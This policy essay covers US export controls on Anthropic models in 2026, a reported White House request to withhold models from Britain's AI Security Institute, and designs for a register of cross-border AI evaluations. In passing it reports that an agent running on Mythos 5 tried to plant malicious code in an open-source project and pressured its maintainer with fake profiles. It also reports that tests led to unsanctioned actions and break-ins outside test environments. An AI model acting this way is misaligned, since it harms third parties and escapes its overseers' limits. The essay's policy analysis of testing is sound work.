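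There is little public evidence of how the order affected foreign researchers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says losing access stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, but there seems to be no published count of projects that stopped. Any count would be hard to interpret, because American researchers lost access to the models on the same evening.

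The effect on Anthropic's staff is also unclear. Several of its best-known employees were born abroad, but Reuters could not determine their citizenship, and the company declined to comment on whether they would lose access. Permanent residents would have been exempt. An engineer on a work visa could have lost access to a model she had helped build, but no such case is publicly documented.

AISI had tested both models before their release. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with such access and had used it to identify risks (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It is not public whether AISI kept any access during the suspension. Its incident report shows that it was testing Mythos 5 on 25 July, so any interruption lasted about six weeks at most.

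### How access returned

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). These partners were American organisations, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. For the next few days, the order therefore separated American users from foreign ones, much as it was written to do.

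On 30 June, 18 days after the licence requirement began, a second letter withdrew it for both models, including for deemed exports. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July, while Anthropic was still working with the government to offer Mythos to more partners.

The known conditions are vague. Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and Lutnick said publicly that the two had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not learn from either statement how resistant to jailbreaks its model would have to be.

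Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had asked about this on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, what would end the licence requirement and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had skipped a public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. The known parts of the two letters that restored access answer few of these questions.

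### From an order to requests

While the directive was still in force, the administration took a softer approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

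An executive order in June promised a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and ruled out a licensing regime. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said no such process existed yet. Officials met technology leaders in August to finalise one. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), it would cover only "closed" models, which their developers tightly control.

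Later that month, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early partners. An administration official disagreed, saying decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. Outsiders could not check which account was right because the administration had declined to publish its framework. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that organisations on the left and right had jointly asked for the framework's release.

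### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear "that no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the institute had not lost early access to every American developer's models.

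Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The company added that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to the Greek news site Enikos. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time.

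Reports of the White House request rely on unnamed sources. According to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico reported the request on 24 September, citing a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter. Mint adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. Because the reports cite officials from both governments, the request very probably happened, but its date, its wording and the models it covered are not public.

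It is uncertain whether the request explains the missing Mythos 5.1 test. The White House may have made the request before 1 September, as Anthropic's mention of coordinating with the government suggests. But Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, and the company may have had its own reasons.

The senior official also told Politico that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". AISI had Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before the public did, so the claim can be true only if American officials reviewed each model before AISI got it. That is possible, since the government reportedly tested Fable before its release.

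### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). NDTV Profit reported that Narayan, the British AI minister, announced AISI's access the next day and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

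The only model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, was Google's, but the September request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement alone therefore did not show that either company had resumed sharing new models. According to The Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. The 17 days are the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The restriction may have lasted longer, particularly if it began with Mythos 5.1.

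On 1 December, AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, both with their safeguards off. OpenAI was evidently giving AISI privileged access again, if it had ever stopped. There is no comparable public evidence that AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

### The case for American review first

The official reason for the September request was to let the United States secure its own systems before partners saw the models. This is a serious argument because a model that is very good at hacking can find unknown ways into computers, and whoever tests it without safeguards learns some of them before defenders can respond.

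AISI's December tests show how much a tester can learn. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route. Both Astra models took control of its research domain in every completed run, devising new techniques as they did so. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. If those techniques also worked against an American agency, the US government would reasonably want to fix the agency's network before another government had the transcripts.

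The argument holds even if Britain is trusted, because every additional organisation with the model or the results is another one that spies could hack or an employee could leak from. AISI's tests in July had also led to unsanctioned actions outside the test environment. Security researchers often follow a similar rule when they report a flaw to a software company and wait for a repair before telling anyone else.

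But this reasoning supports only a head start of known length. Once a developer releases the model, attackers can start looking for the same weaknesses, and a British test that has not begun by then cannot warn anyone beforehand. British and American organisations also use much of the same software. The December range ran on Windows, so a flaw that AISI found there could need repair in both countries. A second team might also notice what the first had missed. The argument applies least well to the June directive, because Fable had already been public for three days.

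### What Britain lost, model by model

| Model | AISI's known access | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before release in June; Mythos 5 again by 25 July | About six weeks at most |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release | None known |
| Mythos 5.1 | None when it launched on 1 September | The pre-release test, and perhaps all access since |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Not public; all launched on 22 September | Possibly the pre-release tests |
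| Gemini 4 Argon | By 12 October | None known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Without safeguards, by 1 December | None known |

Mythos 5.1 is the clearest and probably the most important loss. Its safeguards are looser than those of public models, and Anthropic offers it to organisations that look for security flaws. British officials have no published AISI result on how it would perform against a well-defended network. AISI could at least test the three models of 22 September as an ordinary customer, but only after release and with their safeguards on.

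Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice alongside the December results, telling organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, wrote that the newest models could "perhaps likely" compromise some British company networks on their own. The evidence is limited because the simulated network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, British organisations received a specific warning that they would not have received from an American review kept inside the US government.

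### What the United States learned in exchange

The public record does not show what American officials learned from going first. The government has not published a technical assessment of Fable's jailbreak, a finding about Mythos 5.1 or a list of systems it secured during the September pause. It may have learned a good deal in secret. In June it also gained Anthropic's promise of closer cooperation, but it might have obtained that without cutting off foreigners, since developers were already giving it models voluntarily.

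American politicians have still used British findings. Rep. Casar's office relied partly on AISI's August disclosure about Mythos 5 in a letter to Anthropic about the company's security incidents. AISI had reported that an agent running on the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the project's maintainer. If AISI had not had access to the model, Congress might not have known about this behaviour.

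The American testing centre, CAISSI, is poorly equipped to carry out a first review, though it is the obvious body to do so. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a year of turnover. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. Other staff have left, and in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

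The centre's $10 million a year has to cover a growing amount of work. By May the centre had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). If one team needed ten working days per model, received the three models of 22 September together and tested them one at a time, it would have finished the last one six weeks later. Under the September request, the much better funded AISI would have had to wait for the smaller centre.

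The American government can do more than CAISSI's budget suggests, because officials from other agencies take part in CAISSI's evaluations and the intelligence services have their own experts. Public reports do not say which agency was to carry out the September reviews. If other agencies were to do most of the work, outsiders know even less about the reviewers' methods and how long the reviews take.

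### A request without a deadline, reasons or appeal

The June directive was a poor example of prior approval, since it gave no detailed reasons, end date or criteria for a licence. But because it was a written document, lawyers could compare it with the statute it cited, Legion Legaltech could challenge it in court, and House members could ask about particular clauses. Lutnick also had to end it in writing, so everyone knew when it was over.

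The September request offered almost nothing of this kind. There was no application that set a deadline for officials. Nobody had to explain in writing why AISI should wait for a particular model, so AISI could not correct a mistake or offer better security in return. AISI also had no government decision to appeal, because the administration's stated position was that release decisions belonged to the companies. If Britain complained, Anthropic and the White House could each say the other was responsible.

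OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle have refused the White House request, but Anthropic probably did not treat it as optional. Anthropic had lost its two newest models for 18 days in June, and the government had earlier put it on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Britain relied on diplomacy, which seems to have worked within weeks. The request's informality may have helped, because the White House could drop it without amending a rule or admitting a legal error. The White House could also repeat the request at any time. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, AISI cannot legally compel companies to share models. Parliament would have to pass a law to change that. A small Canadian evaluator in the same position would have no minister to lobby Washington for it, and might not learn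 that its access had stopped because of a request.

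## Would a register of cross-border evaluations track or obstruct them?

Nobody outside the companies and governments involved can list the British tests that the White House reportedly held up in September 2026, or even the tests that went ahead. A register of cross-border evaluations could make that information available, but officials could also use it to find future tests to hold up.

No country appears to keep such a register. The argument for one needs all five of these premises:

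1. Some cross-border evaluations carry risks that governments cannot currently see.
2. A register would capture those evaluations.
3. Officials would use the information.
4. The cost to useful testing would be smaller than the gain.
5. The register would not turn into a veto.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in full, but people who want closer oversight of AI testing have defended several parts of it.

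### Risks that governments cannot see

Outside testers usually work under private contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these contracts are strictly confidential and that developers sometimes do not even disclose who the tester was. Testers can have extensive access. In June METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the results. METR and OpenAI are both American, but a foreign tester could have the same access on the same terms, and neither country's government would necessarily hear about it. The break-ins during tests at Irregular showed that such work can harm third parties.

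A sceptic could reply that the border has little to do with this, since a contractor in Ohio could leave a test connected to the internet just as easily as Irregular did. The border does make an accident harder to investigate, because American officials cannot easily question staff or obtain logs in Tel Aviv. But that is a better reason to register every test that involves special access, and record the tester's country, than to register foreign testers alone.

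### What a register could capture

A duty to report every test of a public model would fail, because a student in Nairobi who spends $20 on prompts would never hear of it. A duty limited to tests that need special access would work much better, because the developer knows about each one. A government could require the developer and the tester to file separately and then compare the entries, a check that FARA lacks. For example, if six developers each gave five outside testers access to four models a year, there would be 120 tests. If the developers filed 120 entries and the testers filed 110, officials would have ten discrepancies to ask about.

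The people who file would still mostly be the ones with nothing to hide. A spy who joins a testing company to copy its results will not mention this on a form. Supporters can best justify a register as a way to find accidents, since honest testers have them too, but they should not then present it as a defence against espionage. A register also covers only companies that the government can compel, so an American register would miss a Canadian laboratory's test of a French model.

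### Whether officials would use it

Once Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed their incidents at Irregular, an official with a register could have looked up Irregular's other customers and called them the same day. Instead, Google's case became public more than six weeks later.

Other registers have a discouraging record. There is little public evidence that Indian officials act on what the designated account reveals, and FARA filings have played no obvious part in prosecutions under the Act. A duty to report incidents might achieve more, because officials would learn about accidents without receiving a list of every uneventful test. California already imposes such a duty on large developers. In November an expert panel proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,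 Anthropic releases*.

But a company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice its first incident at Irregular. Once somebody finds one, a register would help officials look for others like it. A register would therefore be most useful alongside incident reporting, and probably of little use without it.

### The cost to useful testing

A short notice might take an hour to file, since the developer and the tester have already settled the facts in their contract. The greater harm would come from discouraging tests. American developers can mostly choose whether to use outside testers, and the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate". If only foreign testers had to file, a developer could avoid the paperwork by hiring an American one. California's panel wants to make independent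 testing compulsory at every stage of a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). That would stop developers from dropping outside tests, though they could still avoid foreign testers.

Independent researchers might also change what they study. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers who feared losing their accounts studied milder attacks, delayed publication or shared findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they do not show how common such behaviour is. They also concern companies' terms of service rather than a government register. A vague legal duty to register would probably have similar effects, though, because researchers who cannot tell whether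 a test must be registered have a reason to pick a different one.

A government could avoid most of this burden by exempting evaluations of public models and published weights, which most independent researchers use. The rest would fall on developers and on the few testers with special access, who already deal with lawyers. The burden would then be small enough that even occasional use of the register by officials might justify it.

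### From register to veto

The law can make a notice complete as soon as someone files it, as FARA does, so that officials have nothing to approve or refuse. But registers tend to become stricter. Russia's first covered groups that took foreign money and later covered people who took none. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law creating a register of AI auditors. Ten weeks later, before the register had opened, his panel proposed revocable licences for the state's independent verifiers.

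Supporters can point out that the US government cut off foreign users in June without a register. It needed only a letter, and in September apparently only a request. A government determined to block foreign testers therefore does not need a register to do so. Still, a list of upcoming tests with names and dates would make it easier to block particular ones quietly. If the parties file only after the test, officials cannot use the entry to block it, although they could still hold it against the tester next time.

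### California's register of AI auditors

Assembly Bill 1405, which Newsom signed, is the closest precedent. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, argued that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework".

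Newsom has since ordered the agency to open the register earlier. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline. December is probably right, because Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the May date for a separate scheme for verification organisations.

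The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines an AI auditor as any individual or business that examines AI systems or models for someone else. A covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a firm that checked whether OpenAI had done this would probably have to register. A laboratory that measured how well a model writes malware probably would not, unless the measurement was part of such a check. AISI's tests for the British government also seem to fall outside the definition.

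It is less clear whether foreign evaluators must register. The text has no test of nationality, location or funding. Mondaq's lawyers read the duty as applying to persons "in California", but those words do not appear in the section that creates it. A London firm that audits a San Francisco developer entirely by video call seems to be exempt on the lawyers' reading, but the literal wording requires it to register because it is selling a covered audit. A court might hesitate to apply a state law to work done abroad, even for a Californian customer. The agency could settle the question through its power to adopt regulations.

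Auditors must give their business name and contact details, the California laws they audit against, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and their standard procedure, from which they may remove trade secrets. They do not have to list their tests, customers or funders. The audit report goes to the customer, and the auditor keeps a copy for at least ten years. If the register had existed in the summer of 2026 and included Irregular, an official could have read a short description of the company but not found out which developers used it.

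Before the agency can remove an auditor from the register, the law requires it to give written notice of its reasons and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

A companion law, Senate Bill 813, creates a higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney describes as a voluntary framework. These organizations must disclose in annual reports any funding sources relevant to their independence. This is the closest either law comes to requiring disclosure of foreign funding. The broad wording is sensible, because a tester that depends on an American developer has at least as serious a conflict of interest as one with a Swiss grant.

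### Four designs

A government that wanted to record tests as well as testers could choose among several designs. The details in this table are invented for comparison.

| Design | Who files | What they file | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after the test | Developer and tester, separately | Names, countries, model, dates, type of access, any internet connection | Within 14 days of the end of the test |
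| Accreditation of evaluators | Tester | Staff, security, methods and funding | Once, then at each renewal |
| Approval of each test | Tester, with the developer's agreement | The facts in a notice, plus a test plan | Before the test |
| Routing through a national institute | Tester | Test plan, prompts and software | Before the test, which the institute then hosts |

**Notice after the test** causes no delay. It should cover tests with special access well, and officials could use the entries to trace a contractor's other customers. The chilling effect should also be small if the law exempts public models. But a notice filed after the test cannot prevent anything. If a model broke into a company's network on the first day of a month-long test, the register might have no entry for another six weeks. Incidents would need separate and much faster reporting.

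**Accreditation** would reveal who the testers are but not what they test, as in California. Developers might use the information more than officials, because it would help them judge whether an unfamiliar foreign laboratory can keep secrets. Accreditation would delay each tester only once and need not interrupt any particular test. New groups would bear most of the burden, since a three-person laboratory may have no written security policy and nobody free to write one. Withdrawing accreditation could also let a government stop all of a tester's work at once.

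Brundage and colleagues propose a version that would reduce these problems. Accreditation would have several tiers, with extra endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still join an audit in a limited role. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors, would set the standards and could revoke credentials. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that none controlled it alone.

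**Approval of each test** is more intrusive, but it lets officials stop a dangerous plan, such as connecting a model without safeguards to the open internet. Officials would have to read each application, so they would certainly use the information. They would still depend on what the applicant knew, and Irregular's staff did not know their tests were online. Approval would cover fewer tests if testers avoided the procedure by using public models. This design could also cause the most delay, and researchers would avoid subjects they expected officials to refuse.

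**Routing** would produce the fullest records, because the institute would see the prompts, the answers and the network traffic. It could also make testers more independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. California's panel therefore suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own.

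Routing would, however, require foreign testers to show their methods to another government. Many would refuse, especially government institutes. Everyone else would wait in one queue, and CAISSI, the obvious American host, has only $10 million a year. The institute could also easily exclude a tester by repeatedly postponing its test without ever refusing it.

Notice after the test looks like the best of these designs, and voluntary accreditation could usefully supplement it. Requiring approval might be justified for very few activities, such as sending an unreleased model's weights abroad.

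### How much of a two-week window would survive

The effect of a review depends on how much time testers have before a model's release, and that time is often short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, gives several examples. METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before the release. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, assessed GPT-5.5 in eight days. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch.

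Suppose a foreign tester gets access 14 days before release and files that day. The tester cannot start until any review ends, and the developer does not move the release date. The table also shows the shortest and longest real access windows.

| Rule | Days left of 14 | Days left of 7 | Days left of 28 | If the model is already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day notice | 14 | 7 | 28 | Test starts at once |
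| 10-day review | 4 | 0 | 18 | Test starts 10 days later |
| 90-day review | 0 | 0 | 0 | Test starts 90 days later |

Four days would be enough for Irregular, which usually finishes in 48 to 72 hours, but SecureBio would have half the time it took to evaluate GPT-5.5. Under the 90-day review, applicants would get an answer 76 days after the release.

The developer could avoid some of the loss by applying earlier. If it named the tester and the type of test ten days before the model was ready, the review would finish as the window opened. Officials would have to approve a general plan, since the final model would not exist yet. For a 90-day review, the developer would have to choose its testers three months before launch. It could also postpone the release, but a company racing its competitors is more likely to leave out the foreign tester.

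If the model is already public, there is no pre-release period to miss, and the delay does harm by leaving users uninformed for longer. The results may also be out of date by the time the review ends. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so a 90-day review that began with the first release would have ended six days after the second.

Published weights are different because old copies stay in use, so a late test can still be valuable. But a review would hold back only the testers who obeyed it, while anyone else could download the weights and start looking for weaknesses the same day. Because the developer cannot recall the copies, users depend on an early warning, and a review would delay that warning without making anyone safer.

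### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Even without a government register, people who test public models risk account suspension and legal action from the companies that make them. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They asked developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from suspension. A company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for users to keep out people who only pretend to do research.

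An expert report that Newsom commissioned called for a safe harbour in June 2025, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Brundage and colleagues also favour one, and would extend it to auditors, whom a developer might sue if an honest but unfavourable result hurt its share price. But they warn that if neither the developer nor the auditor were liable, someone who suffered harm could have nobody to claim against. Their version would therefore protect only people who could show that they had met its conditions, such as responsible disclosure and no misuse of sensitive information.

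Developers could make most of these promises now, without a new law. But a promise binds only the company that makes it. If a tester in Kenya accidentally caused an American model to attack a hospital's computers in Brazil, the hospital could still sue and Brazilian prosecutors could still bring charges. Governments would have to agree on protection for testers in such cases, and none appear to have done so. Any agreement should probably still let the hospital sue.

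If filing a notice with the register earned testers of public models a legal safe harbour, some would file voluntarily, and officials would learn about work they could not otherwise find. But filing should not be the only way to qualify, because a student who had never heard of the register might then look suspicious merely for being absent from it.

### Mutual recognition

A single test can fall under several governments. Suppose the tester, the developer and the server are in three different countries, each with a 10-day review. If the reviews happen one after another, the tester waits 30 days and misses the 14-day window. If the three countries accepted one another's decisions, the tester would wait 10 days and have four left. This recognition could cover a tester's accreditation, permission for a test, or the results.

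The natural place to negotiate this is the international network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include Britain, the United States, Kenya and the European Union. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), issued in July, gives guidance on third-party evaluators. Shared methods would make recognition easier, but no member appears obliged to accept another's results. According to the AI Security Institute, the network's discussions left open how flexible report templates should be and how much evaluators should reveal about their methods.

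California may provide a small example sooner. Under Senate Bill 813, the state must let organisations reuse audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq cautions that reuse is not automatic and requires comparing the two sets of rules. A Canadian audit might still count towards the Californian requirements, which would save a small evaluator from repeating the work.

Agreeing on methods would not remove the political obstacle. The British and American institutes had been testing models together since 2024, yet the White House still reportedly wanted American officials to see new models first. The United States could more easily accept a British result about a public model than promise Britain access to an unreleased one. China does not belong to the network, so even full recognition among members would not help a tester in Beijing.

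### What a public register would disclose

Competitors could learn a good deal about a developer's plans from a public register. If a filing appeared as soon as a test began, an entry for an unnamed OpenAI model would suggest a launch was perhaps two weeks away. The choice of tester could reveal more, since a developer that hired biologists a second time might be fixing a problem they found the first time.

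Attackers could also use the register's entries. If an entry showed that a small laboratory had spent three weeks testing a model without safeguards, spies would know where to look for the transcripts, and the laboratory might well have weaker security than the developer. Publishing the prompts would be worse, because some would work as instructions for misuse. Developers might also train later models on the prompts, which would make the test useless.

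The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* addresses a similar problem in evaluators' reports and recommends as much transparency as possible by default. According to the AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute would still withhold details such as data on chemical and biological hazards and successful jailbreaks. Brundage and colleagues also accept that the scope of an audit should often stay private, but argue that readers need to know who did the assessment, when, why and how.

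A register could therefore keep entries confidential until the model's release and then publish the tester, the dates, the type of access and any restrictions on publication. Readers would find the restrictions especially useful, and attackers would learn almost nothing from them. METR voluntarily disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post, but other testers might not disclose such conditions. Tests of models that are never released would need a different rule, such as publication after a year.

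Even a confidential register would pose a security risk, because the government would hold a list of the laboratories with the most sensitive results. It could limit the damage from a theft by not asking for test plans or results. Before anyone files, it should also decide what it will publish, since American universities are already in court over donor names they reported under a promise of confidentiality.
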